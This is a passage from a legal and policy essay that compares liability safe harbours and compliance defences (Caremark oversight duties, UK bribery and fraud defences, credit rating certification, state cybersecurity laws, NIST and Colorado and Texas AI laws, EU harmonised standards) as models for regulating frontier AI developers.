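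On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced separate guidance on compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the US government now calls "Super Intelligence". Officials emphasised controls on AI agents, real-time monitoring of a system's effects and independent testing (EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026)). The guidance gives AI developers a reason to record these steps, but it is for prosecutors and does not protect a developer from a lawsuit by someone its model has injured.

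### Directors' duty to monitor

The sentencing guidelines also influenced Delaware corporate law. In the mid-1990s Caremark, a healthcare company, pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250m after the government accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to stop it. In *Caremark* (1996), Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that a board must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing important information to its attention, partly because the guidelines had given companies a financial reason to have compliance programmes.

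Directors breach this duty only if they make no good-faith effort to set up a monitoring system, or set one up and then consciously ignore it. Allen called a claim for breach possibly the hardest in corporate law for a shareholder to win. But a breach counts as bad faith, so neither the business judgment rule nor a liability waiver protects the directors.

For two decades courts dismissed most of these claims. Then, in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed one to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The directors cited Blue Bell's safety manuals, audits and government inspections. The court replied that none of this showed that the board itself monitored food safety. The board had no committee for the subject and no regular time to discuss it, and its minutes did not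 record that managers had told it about repeated warnings from the plants. The court considered food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

In the *Boeing* case (2021), shareholders sued the company's directors over two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. Boeing had engineers and internal procedures devoted to safety, and the Federal Aviation Administration had certified the aircraft. But the shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that there was no established way for employees' safety complaints to reach the directors. They also alleged that the board had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The Delaware Court of Chancery let the claim against the directors proceed.

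The courts in both cases were deciding whether to dismiss the claim, so they assumed the allegations were true. Neither case went to trial. Blue Bell's directors settled for $60m and Boeing's for $237.5m, which insurers paid.

In these decisions, the courts looked beyond the company's paperwork, but only at what its board did. A month after *Boeing*, the same court dismissed a claim against Marriott's directors over a data breach that exposed information about up to 500 million hotel guests. The board had received regular briefings on cybersecurity and had hired outside consultants. The surest protection for directors is therefore a committee that meets regularly and keeps minutes, which a board can arrange without making the product any safer. Shareholders can still use the minutes as evidence, as they used internal records in both *Marchand* and *Boeing*, but Senate Bill 21 has since made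 such records harder to get.

### Cosmetic compliance

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued that compliance programmes may do little to prevent misconduct and often exist for show. Lawmakers leave the details of an effective programme vague, and companies fill them in with help from lawyers and consultants who sell compliance services. The companies and their advisers all benefit from structures that look impressive but change little. Courts cannot easily observe how hard a company is trying to comply, so they accept the programme's visible structure as evidence of effort. A company that intends to break the law can set up the same structure as easily as an honest company can. As a result, deterrence is weaker and companies spend money on programmes that do not work.

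Some evidence supports Krawiec. *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers, 2002) found that the practices the guidelines recommend did not reduce violations of workplace safety law at large companies. For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes posed as an employee with a complaint and contacted the reporting hotlines of about 250 companies. At about a fifth of them, something got in the way of making a report, though all of these companies could have told a court that they had a hotline.

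Other studies suggest that some programmes work. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed more than a million internal reports and found that companies whose employees used these systems more later faced fewer government fines and serious lawsuits. That could be because hotlines catch problems early, or because employees at well-run companies trust the hotlines more. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed diversity programmes at 708 workplaces. Training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management, but making particular people responsible for progress did more.

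In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel found that companies that had promised to police their own environmental compliance were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them closely. Safe harbours that reduce inspections as well as liability may therefore weaken compliance. None of these studies directly tests whether legal credit leads companies to build better programmes, which is the most important question for a safe harbour.

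Defenders of compliance credit reply that withholding it would make matters worse. Jennifer Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) explains why. A company that monitors its staff prevents some crimes but also uncovers others, and its records help prosecutors convict it. Suppose that a company's employees commit 20 crimes a year and the authorities discover two, each of which brings a $10m fine, for a total of $20m. Monitoring would halve the number of crimes to ten but bring four to light, which would raise the total to $40m. Even if monitoring were free, the company would be better off without it. If an effective programme reduced each fine by 60%, as it does in the basic case under the guidelines, the company would pay $16m in fines and would save money overall as long as monitoring cost less than $4m.

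AI developers face the same problem with their test reports, so Arlen's argument is a good reason to give them some credit for testing. That credit need not be full immunity, since the company in the example monitors its staff even though it still pays 40% of each fine.

The argument depends on courts and prosecutors being able to tell real monitoring from cosmetic monitoring. If they cannot, the company in the example will buy a cheap programme that detects nothing and still get the discount on the two crimes the authorities discover anyway, paying $8m instead of $16m. Soltes's calls show that outsiders can check some parts of a programme easily. Checking the whole programme takes longer and requires more judgement, which makes the credit less certain.

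### The British defences

In Britain, prevention procedures can be a complete defence. The Bribery Act 2010 makes a company guilty if someone acting on its behalf pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company proves it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. Parliament later created a similar offence of failing to prevent fraud, with a defence of "reasonable procedures".

| | Bribery | Fraud |
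|---|---|---|
| In force since | July 2011 | September 2025 |
| Companies covered | All sizes | Those with at least two of: more than 250 employees, more than £36m in turnover, more than £18m in assets |
| What the company must prove | It had adequate procedures to prevent bribery | It had the procedures that were reasonable in the circumstances, or it was reasonable to have none |

In both cases the company must show that its defence is more likely true than not. Government guidance on each offence sets out six similar principles, including risk assessment, commitment from senior managers, and monitoring. Neither set of guidance is a checklist, and the government warns that following its advice on fraud does not guarantee protection.

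The wording was changed because of a worry that, if an employee had paid a bribe, a jury might conclude that the procedures were not "adequate" simply because they had failed to stop it. The procedures would then be judged by their outcome, a standard no defendant could meet. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2019 that "adequate" should mean much the same as "reasonable in all the circumstances". "Reasonable" is still the safer word for companies, because the jury then has to consider what the company could have been expected to do. The fraud defence also covers companies that face so little risk that they need no procedures.

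Courts have had few chances to explain either word. In the Bribery Act's first 14 years, only one company, Skansen Interiors, seems to have argued the defence before a jury. Skansen was a London refurbishment firm with about 30 employees, and its managing director had paid bribes to win contracts worth £6m. New managers discovered the payments, stopped another one and reported them to the police. Skansen argued that a small local business did not need elaborate procedures, and that its financial controls and the anti-bribery clauses in its contracts were enough. The jury convicted it in 2018. By then Skansen had no assets, so the judge imposed no penalty.

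Juries do not give reasons, so nobody knows what else Skansen should have done. Larger companies have avoided the question by pleading guilty, as Petrofac and Glencore did, or by making deferred prosecution agreements, as Rolls-Royce and Airbus did. The term "reasonable procedures" is hardly better understood. Having such procedures has also been a defence to a tax evasion offence since 2017, but the tax authority brought its first charge under that law only in 2025. The fraud offence covers only crimes committed since September 2025, so case law on it will take years to develop.

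This undermines much of the certainty the defences are meant to provide. The public record contains several examples of inadequate procedures and hardly any of adequate ones, because prosecutors who find a company's procedures convincing may drop the case. Companies have to rely on general guidance and on law firms, which have little reason to advise doing less. The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, has revised its guidance on evaluating compliance programmes, and Ethena's *Quarterly Compliance Round-up* (2026) notes that the new version emphasises a proactive approach. But prosecutors' guidance does not bind a jury. A cautious company may therefore overspend, as firms do under vague negligence law, and still settle if prosecutors accuse it.

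A safe harbour for frontier AI developers could take even longer to clarify, because there are only a handful of them and each would have strong reasons to settle. A regulator could help by publishing its reasons when it clears a developer as well as when it penalises one.

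## Credit ratings as private certificates

Lawmakers who want more certainty than a test of "reasonable procedures" offers can let a private firm certify compliance in advance. American financial regulators did this with credit ratings, which are opinions about how likely a debt is to be repaid. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. Their top rating is AAA, and bonds rated BBB or above count as "investment grade". The borrowers who needed good ratings chose the agency and paid its fee.

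### How ratings gained legal force

In 1975 the SEC let securities brokers hold less capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) against bonds with high ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies. Other regulators wrote similar rules. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) lists banks, insurers and pension funds among the institutions affected. Some could buy only investment-grade bonds, while others needed less capital if their bonds had better ratings. Under a 2001 rule, for example, an American bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans, but only $1.60 for every $100 of AAA securities backed by similar loans.

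A bank that bought AAA securities met its legal requirement whether or not the rating was right. Relying on ratings saved supervisors from assessing thousands of bonds themselves, but it also gave banks a reason to want high ratings even when they did not believe them.

The agencies had legal protection of their own. If a company quotes an expert, such as an accountant or engineer, in the registration statement for a public offering, the expert must consent. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can then sue the expert over important errors without proving intent to mislead. The expert has a defence if it proves that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds for its opinion.

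In 1977 the SEC considered letting companies quote credit ratings in these statements, but the agencies said they would refuse consent. The SEC wanted investors to see the ratings, so in 1982 it adopted Rule 436(g), which exempted recognised agencies from Section 11. The agencies did not have to follow any prescribed steps in return. According to its *Concept Release on Possible Rescission of Rule 436(g)* (2009), the SEC had expected the fraud laws to keep standards high, but courts rarely held agencies liable for fraud. Unrecognised agencies remained liable under Section 11, which made it harder for them to compete.

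### How the ratings failed

In the 2000s the agencies earned much of their income from rating a newer kind of security. An investment bank would pool thousands of mortgages and sell the right to the repayments in layers called tranches. Losses fell on the bottom tranche first, so the top one could be much safer than the average loan. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) did the same with other debts, often including the lower tranches of mortgage securities.

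Investors wanted accurate ratings for these products, but the banks paying for the ratings wanted high ones, which made the securities easier to sell. Agencies were supposed to stay honest to protect their reputations. However, as Becker and Milbourn point out, defaults are rare and can take years, so investors are slow to discover that an agency has become careless. The agencies received their fees at once, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the three agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3bn in 2002 to more than $6bn in 2007, mostly because of complex products.

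Banks could also shop for a certifier. Griffin and Tang (2009) explain in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* that a bank that could not agree with an agency could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another. Such shopping inflates certificates even if every certifier is honest. Suppose that 70% of a CDO deserves an AAA rating, and that three agencies estimate the figure at 66%, 70% and 74%. The estimates are correct on average, but the bank hires the agency with the highest one.

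The agencies seem to have responded by lowering their standards. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. If shopping alone explained the inflation, the tranches with one rating should have performed worse, since the other agency had presumably been less generous. The paper also found that an agency tended to rate more generously than its own model supported when its competitor used more lenient assumptions.

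Banks had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they could predict a CDO's rating before applying and redesign it until it passed. According to *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010), many of the new products were engineered to get high ratings from error-prone simulations. AI certifiers will similarly have to choose whether to disclose their tests in advance. A developer that knows the test can prepare for it properly, but it can also train its model to pass without making the model safer.

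The agencies had little experience of how the new, riskier mortgages would perform if house prices fell nationwide, and their models were very sensitive to assumptions about this. Suppose a pool contains 100 equal loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and borrowers who default repay nothing. The top tranche loses money only if more than 20 loans default. If defaults are independent, the chance of this is less than one in a million. If the loans all default together in a housing slump or not at all, the chance is 5%. The average loss on the pool is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from data on average losses which assumption is right.

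Inexperience only partly excuses the agencies, though. Senate investigators published internal documents showing that Moody's and S&P had ignored their own warnings about the mortgage market, as Insurance Journal (2011) reported.

### How wrong the ratings were

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official inquiry into the 2008 crisis, reported that Moody's gave AAA ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Only six private-sector American companies had that rating in early 2010. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. The commission concluded that the crisis could not have happened without the rating agencies.

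A downgrade is not the same as a loss, however. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, traced payments on home-mortgage securities issued up to 2008 without government backing. Those rated AAA had lost 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. That is far more than investors should expect from AAA securities, but Ospina and Uhlig call the misrating modest and doubt that it was a major cause of the crisis. They did not study CDOs, and accept that the agencies misjudged those much more badly. *Credit Rating Crisis* attributes 42% of financial institutions' write-downs worldwide to CDOs backed by mortgages and similar debts.

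The downgrades themselves also caused damage, because regulators had tied capital requirements to ratings. Under the 2001 rule, a bank whose security fell from AAA to BB needed $16 of capital per $100 instead of $1.60, even if the security later paid in full. An AI law that relied on certificates could cause a similar shock if a certifier discovered a flaw in its test and had to withdraw many certificates at once.

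Griffin and Tang provide the most direct evidence of what went wrong inside an agency. They compared the AAA share of 916 CDOs with the share that a leading agency's own model supported. The actual share was 12.1 percentage points higher on average, and 84% of the agency's adjustments were upward. The fifth of CDOs that did worst in the model received the largest upward adjustments. On average, the model supported AAA ratings for 42.6% of their value, but the agency rated 69.4% AAA. Insurance, other protections for investors and the manager's experience did not explain the adjustments.

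CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. The agency had also applied too weak a standard for default risk. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its requirement for AA. Given both problems, the 2012 version of the study concludes that the typical AAA tranche had only enough protection against losses for a BBB rating. The model had serious flaws, but investors would have been better off if the agency had followed it. Discretion is useful when a certifier knows something that its test misses, but here the agency's discretion mostly benefited its customers.

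Becker and Milbourn used Fitch's growth as a competitor to Moody's and S&P to test whether competition improved corporate bond ratings, as regulators had long hoped it would. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch had a larger share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. Where competition was weak, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with 2.2 times where competition was strong.

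Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch expanded most, which suggests that defaults there were not inherently harder to predict. They suggest that competition weakened agencies' incentive to protect their reputations by reducing the future profits a good reputation could bring. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) disputes the result, finding no ratings inflation after further controls for differences between industries. Competition may not always make certifiers worse, but this research offers little evidence that it makes them better when the certified party chooses the certifier.

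### The repeal of Rule 436(g)

The Dodd-Frank Act cancelled Rule 436(g) in July 2010. The agencies again refused consent, as they had said in 1977 that they would. Companies selling ordinary bonds could leave the rating out of the registration statement. But the SEC required sellers of asset-backed securities, which are backed by pools of debts such as car loans, to disclose any rating on which the sale depended. These sellers could not disclose the rating without the agency's consent, and most could not sell the securities without a rating.

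The market stalled at once. Ford's finance company pulled a $1.08bn sale of securities backed by car loans, according to American Banker's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*. On 22 July, the day the repeal took effect, the SEC's staff wrote that they would not recommend action against sellers that left out the ratings. Ford's sale then went ahead. The relief was due to expire after six months, but in November the staff extended it "pending further notice" in the SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010). The head of an industry group said the whole public market would have closed in January without the extension, according to American Banker's *SEC Extends No-Action Letter on 436(G) Repeal*.

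The Massachusetts Attorney General objected that such letters only describe how the SEC will enforce its rules and do not change whether a company is breaking them. In January 2022, Americans for Financial Reform (2022) and others asked the SEC to withdraw the relief, arguing that it contradicted the Act. The SEC appears never to have done so. A rating agency is therefore liable as an expert if it consents to a company quoting its rating, but it can avoid that liability by refusing consent, and investors can still find the rating elsewhere.

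Section 11 covers only registered offerings, and banks sold CDOs mainly through private placements. Rule 436(g) therefore made little difference to the worst ratings, and its repeal would have made little difference even if fully enforced. Investors and governments could still sue over those ratings under other laws. S&P later paid about $1.4bn and Moody's about $864m to settle government claims about their pre-crisis ratings.

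Dodd-Frank also required federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, which reduced the legal effect of a wrong rating. But issuers still choose and pay the agencies. The Senate voted in 2010 for a board that would assign agencies to new structured securities, but the final Act only required the SEC to study the idea and consider such a system. The SEC has not created one.

### The case for private certifiers

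Ratings were useful for most of their history. They let investors compare tens of thousands of bonds on one scale without each investor having to do the same research. The 7.7-fold difference in defaults shows that S&P could distinguish safer companies from riskier ones when competition was weak, even though the companies it rated were paying it.

Public officials did not obviously do better than the rating agencies. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that bank supervisors kept rating troubled institutions as sound, often until just before they collapsed. A government office would probably also struggle to match what AI companies pay people who can test frontier models. A private certifier could hire more easily, assess a new model within weeks and revise its methods without waiting for new regulations.

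The agencies' objections to liability also have some merit. Moody's told the SEC in 1994 that a rating is an opinion about risk, so a default does not prove the rating was wrong. Similarly, a certifier could be right that a model had a 1% chance of causing an accident, and the accident could still happen. Others warned that agencies facing lawsuits would consider only what they could measure, and the SEC acknowledged that liability might drive smaller agencies out of the market.

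These arguments are strongest when the certifier has many customers and can often compare its judgements with what happened. Corporate bonds come fairly close to meeting both conditions. Frontier AI looks more like CDOs, with a few large customers, rapidly changing products and no long record of failures.

### Who pays, who chooses and who is liable

A law such as California's bill to certify AI models needs to prevent developers from buying lenient certificates. Developers could still pay for certification, since the strangers a model might injure cannot and taxpayers may not want to, but a regulator could collect the fees and assign the certifier, so that certifiers would not lose business by being strict. Letting developers choose is especially risky in frontier AI, because there are so few of them that a certifier might lose much of its income by losing one. If developers do choose, they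 should at least have to disclose every certifier they approached, including those that refused to certify the model.

Liability gives the certifier a further reason to be careful. In the worked example at the start, a developer could reach a safe harbour by spending $3m on care, or spend only $2m and leave others with $4m of expected harm. A false certificate would let the developer reach the safe harbour while spending only $2m, so it would pay up to $1m extra to get one. A certifier that expected to pay more than a quarter of the damages would have no reason to sell it. The certifier needs enough assets or insurance to pay its share, but it need not bear the whole loss. It could also have the defence of reasonable investigation that Section 11 gives other experts.

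If a law protects both the developer and the certifier, an injured person may have nobody to sue. A legislature could instead protect a developer only if its certifier had agreed in writing to accept liability. If every certifier refused, developers could still release their models under ordinary liability. If the law required a certificate before release, however, those refusals would block every release, and officials would face the same pressure to waive the certifiers' liability as the SEC's staff did in 2010.

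## Defences tied to published standards: cybersecurity and AI

A legislature can also protect firms that follow a standard written by another body, without requiring a certificate. Several American states have done this for companies that lose personal data to hackers. These laws are a closer precedent for an AI safe harbour than the rules on forecasts or buyouts, because the strongest of them can defeat a damages claim by an ordinary person harmed by the company's carelessness.

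### Ohio's data-breach law

In 2012 hackers stole millions of records from the insurer Nationwide, and state attorneys general spent five years investigating. According to *Carrot Beats Stick* (Curtiss, 2026), the settlement talks kept returning to what "reasonable" security required, which nobody could answer. Ohio's attorney general, Mike DeWine, asked a group of lawyers and technologists to propose an answer and a way to get businesses to adopt it. They recommended offering firms legal protection instead of threatening them, and Ohio's law took effect in November 2018.

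The Ohio Revised Code's chapter *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* gives a business an affirmative defence to tort claims (claims for a civil wrong, such as negligence) alleging that poor security led to a data breach. To qualify, the business must maintain and comply with a written security programme, which must "reasonably conform" to a recognised framework. These frameworks include the Cybersecurity Framework and two more detailed catalogues from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. They also include the international ISO 27000 standards and the controls published by the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit. Hospitals, banks and other regulated firms can rely on the federal security rules that already bind them.

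The programme's scale depends on the size, complexity, activities and resources of the business, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of security tools. A dentist's office therefore does not need the same defences as a bank. When the publisher of a framework revises it, firms have a year to comply with the new version.

Ray (2022), in *Ohio's Data Protection Act and/as a Process-Based Approach to "Reasonable" Security*, argues that the law in effect defines reasonable security as a process. The listed frameworks mostly tell a firm to identify and respond to its own risks, so a firm can qualify for the defence by managing risk properly, even if hackers get in.

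That flexibility makes the defence harder to prove. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims* points out that many of the frameworks are general and tend to lack a formal certification process. (The ISO standards are an exception, since auditors can certify a firm against ISO 27001.) The defence also does not cover claims for breach of contract or statute, which customers often add to a negligence claim.

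### Connecticut, Utah and Texas

Other states copied much of Ohio's wording but changed what a firm gets for complying.

| | Ohio, 2018 | Connecticut, 2021 | Utah, 2021 | Texas, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Defence to tort claims | No punitive damages | Defence to claims about security, response to a breach and notice to victims | No exemplary (punitive) damages |
| Firms covered | All sizes | All sizes | All sizes | Fewer than 250 employees |
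| Adjustment for size | Five factors, including resources | Four factors, excluding resources | Five factors, including resources | Three tiers by number of employees |
| Time to adopt a revised framework | One year | Six months | One year, or a reasonable time for government rules | One year, or longer if the framework allows it |
| Express exception | None | Gross negligence, or wilful or wanton conduct | Known threat that the firm failed to address in reasonable time | None |

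Connecticut's legislators considered a full defence, but trial lawyers objected that it would be unfair, according to Government Technology. The compromise, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Incentivizing the Adoption of Cybersecurity Standards for Businesses* (2021), protects firms only from punitive damages. It may protect almost nobody, because Connecticut courts generally award those damages only for reckless, wilful or wanton conduct, and the act withdraws its protection for much the same conduct. Curtiss doubts that the act gives firms enough reason to comply.

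Texas has nearly the opposite problem, because its law helps only firms that have done something worse than ordinary carelessness. The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025) protects firms from exemplary damages, which Texas courts award only when a claimant proves fraud, malice or gross negligence, and it has no exception for any of these. Victims can still recover their actual losses, which they may be unable to do in Ohio.

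The Texas law is clearer than Ohio's about what a small firm must do. A firm with fewer than 20 employees needs only simplified measures, such as a password policy and staff training. One with 20 to 99 employees needs moderate measures, including the most basic group of the Center for Internet Security's controls. Only firms with 100 or more must follow a full framework. Headcount is easy to check but a poor measure of danger, since a company with 15 employees may hold millions of medical records. It would be a poor measure for AI developers too, since a small team with enough computing power can train a dangerous model.

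Utah's *Cybersecurity Affirmative Defense Act* (2021) deals more directly with what a firm knew. A firm loses the defence if it had actual notice of a threat, failed to take known remedies within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result. A risk assessment does not count as notice. This exclusion avoids punishing firms for looking for their own weaknesses, the problem Arlen identified in corporate criminal law. But a firm can also discover a weakness through its own assessment, leave it unfixed and still claim the defence, provided it otherwise complied with its programme. Including the same exclusion in an AI law would be a serious mistake, because a developer learns about its model's most dangerous abilities mainly from its own tests.

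Iowa tried to replace Ohio's factors with a number. In Iowa, a security programme is large enough if it costs at least as much as the firm's "maximum probable loss", which is the possible damage multiplied by its probability. Curtiss notes that the data for this calculation are often poor and that a firm could exploit the uncertainty. In the worked example at the start, a developer spent $2m on care and had a 4% chance of causing $100m of harm. Its expected loss was $4m, so it would not qualify. If it estimated the chance at 2%, it would qualify without spending more.

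Some states limit firms' liability without requiring them to follow any framework. Tennessee and Nebraska bar class actions over cyberattacks unless the firm was at least grossly negligent, according to Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026). This may protect firms more than Ohio's defence does, since few people would sue alone over a stolen address.

### Little evidence from courts or breaches

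Firms seem to have almost never used Ohio's defence in court. Bob Hackett, a state senator who co-sponsored the law, told Government Technology some years after it passed that he knew of no case testing it. Curtiss wrote in 2026 that courts had not tested the law, but relied on that interview. No court therefore seems to have explained how closely a programme must follow a published standard to "reasonably conform" to it, or whether a firm that misses one software update has failed to comply with its own programme.

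Hackett suggested that the law might be discouraging people from suing, but other explanations are possible too. Many breach cases settle, or fail early because the victims cannot show that they lost anything. A firm may find it cheaper to settle than to argue over its security records. A national company may also be sued in a state without such a law.

There is no good evidence on whether these laws have improved security either. Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security, which publishes one of the listed frameworks, called the approach promising but told Government Technology that it was unclear how many companies were doing more because of it. Shackelford and colleagues (2023) found little data on firms' security practices, so they surveyed organisations in Indiana, where a proposed safe harbour had failed. About 94% of medium and large organisations had taken steps to prevent cyber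 incidents, compared with 74% of small ones. But only about 6% of those invited gave complete answers, and the survey did not compare Indiana with a state that had a safe harbour.

Researchers could make that comparison. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* used the different dates on which states began requiring firms to tell victims about breaches, and found no decrease in the number or size of breaches. Notification laws also bring more breaches to light, which makes their effect on breaches harder to measure. This problem is smaller for safe harbours, because every state already required notification when Ohio's law took effect. Until someone does the study, the spread of safe-harbour laws shows that legislators and businesses like them, which is weak support for copying them in AI.

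### NIST's framework for AI

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress told it to develop one. The framework is voluntary and applies to any organisation that builds or uses AI. It groups its advice under four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers a system's context and the harm it might do, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers deciding what to do about the results. The four functions contain 72 outcomes that an organisation should aim for. One is that the organisation decides whether a system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should go ahead.

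The framework does not specify how much risk an organisation should accept. Suppose two developers test similar models and find that each gives a novice useful help with a dangerous laboratory procedure in 3% of attempts. One developer has set its limit at 5% and releases its model, while the other has set its limit at 1% and does not. An auditor could confirm that both measured the risk, compared it with a limit and recorded a decision, but could not tell either developer whether its limit was right.

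NIST had good reason to leave the limit open, because the same framework has to serve both a bank that screens loan applications and a company that trains frontier models, and a single limit would be wrong for most users. The framework is useful to people who want to manage risk well, but a firm that only wants legal protection can meet its terms by setting limits that are easy to meet.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation, and a company can hire an auditor to certify that it meets them. The certificate covers the company's management system, so it does not establish that any particular model is safe.

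### Colorado's defence that never took effect

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first broad American law to give NIST's AI framework a role in a legal defence. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by those systems.

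The act offered two forms of protection. First, the court would presume that a company had taken reasonable care if it had followed the act's own steps. For example, a developer had to give its customers information about the system's training data, limits and testing. A business using the system generally had to have a risk management programme, and the act named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for it.

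Second, a company had an affirmative defence if it discovered a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, cured it, and otherwise complied with the latest version of NIST's framework or an equivalent. This defence was better designed than Utah's rule on risk assessments because it let a company look for problems without fear of penalties but required it to fix what it found.

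Both protections applied only when the state attorney general sued. A rejected job applicant could still bring a claim under ordinary discrimination law, and the company could not use the act's presumption or defence against that claim.

The 2024 act never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Its start date moved from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, and it faced a federal legal challenge and heavy criticism from industry, according to Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced the act.

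The replacement drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The old presumption of reasonable care is also gone, since companies no longer have to prove such care. Companies must keep records and tell people about automated decisions, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. The new law is due to start on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI could delay it.

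Colorado's experience therefore leaves open whether companies would have gamed the defence, but it shows that a safe harbour may not be enough to make them accept a new duty.

### Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act

Texas passed a narrower law in 2025, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main prohibitions depend on intent. For example, a company may not develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or intentionally design one to encourage people to harm themselves or commit crimes. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give a company 60 days to cure the violation. Penalties reach $200,000 for a violation that cannot be cured.

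A company has a defence if someone else used its system in a prohibited way, or if it discovered the violation through feedback, through adversarial testing or by following a state agency's guidelines. It also has a defence if it discovered the violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The profile, published in July 2024, adapts NIST's general AI risk framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists 12 kinds of risk and more than 200 suggested actions. Because the actions are only suggestions, it is hard to know what "substantial" compliance would mean.

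The Texas act also presumes that a company used reasonable care, without requiring it to follow any steps first. Unlike Colorado's defence, Texas's does not expressly require the company to cure what it discovered, though the 60-day notice gives it a strong reason to.

These defences probably add little. A company breaks the rule only if it intends its model to encourage self-harm, and a company that discovers this behaviour through testing probably did not intend it. A company that did intend it would already know. The defences may matter more when management discovers what one of its teams has done. Like Colorado's, they do not stop an injured person from suing under other laws.

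### Who can revise the standard

These laws usually refer to the "current", "latest" or "most recent" version of a standard, so the legislature does not have to update its list. This also lets the standard's publisher change the conditions of legal protection.

Cybersecurity laws tied to published standards have coped reasonably well with revisions to those standards. NIST published the first version of its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014, a minor revision in 2018 and a larger one in February 2024, which added a governance function and widened the framework beyond critical infrastructure. Firms relying on the framework had until August 2024 to adopt the changes in Connecticut and until February 2025 in Ohio. The 2024 revision also dropped the framework's original title, which referred to critical infrastructure. The Texas legislature still used that title in its law a year later, evidently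 because it copied an old list, though judges are unlikely to deny a firm protection over the name.

During a grace period, a firm can follow the old version of a standard and keep its protection, even if the publisher changed the standard because attackers had found a way around it. A short deadline reduces this danger but may drive small firms out of the scheme, as Curtiss fears Connecticut's six-month deadline will.

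Publishers can also revise a standard for reasons that have little to do with safety. NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and answers to the president. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI framework. Colorado's act, which was meant to prevent discrimination, was then still due to take effect. A federal administration that disagreed with that purpose could have weakened one of the benchmarks in the state's law without a vote in the state legislature.

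Colorado's act depended less on any single framework because it also accepted ISO/IEC 42001 and equivalent frameworks. But a longer list lets a company choose the easiest framework. Texas's cybersecurity law has the broadest list, with nine named general frameworks plus "other similar frameworks or standards". A legislature could instead name a particular version and have a state agency decide whether to accept each revision. That would keep control within the state, but the agency might never make those decisions.

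### The European presumption of conformity

The EU relies on outside standards more formally. Under the AI Act, the European Commission asks two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to turn the law's general requirements into technical ones. The Commission can then publish a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a "harmonised standard". Regulators must presume that a high-risk system built to that standard complies with the requirements it covers. If the standard covers accuracy but not human oversight, the developer still has to show in another way that the system meets the human oversight requirement.

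The Commission's check before publication is a safeguard that the American state laws lack. Existing international standards do not automatically pass it. For example, the Commission's researchers have noted that ISO/IEC 42001 focuses on risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights.

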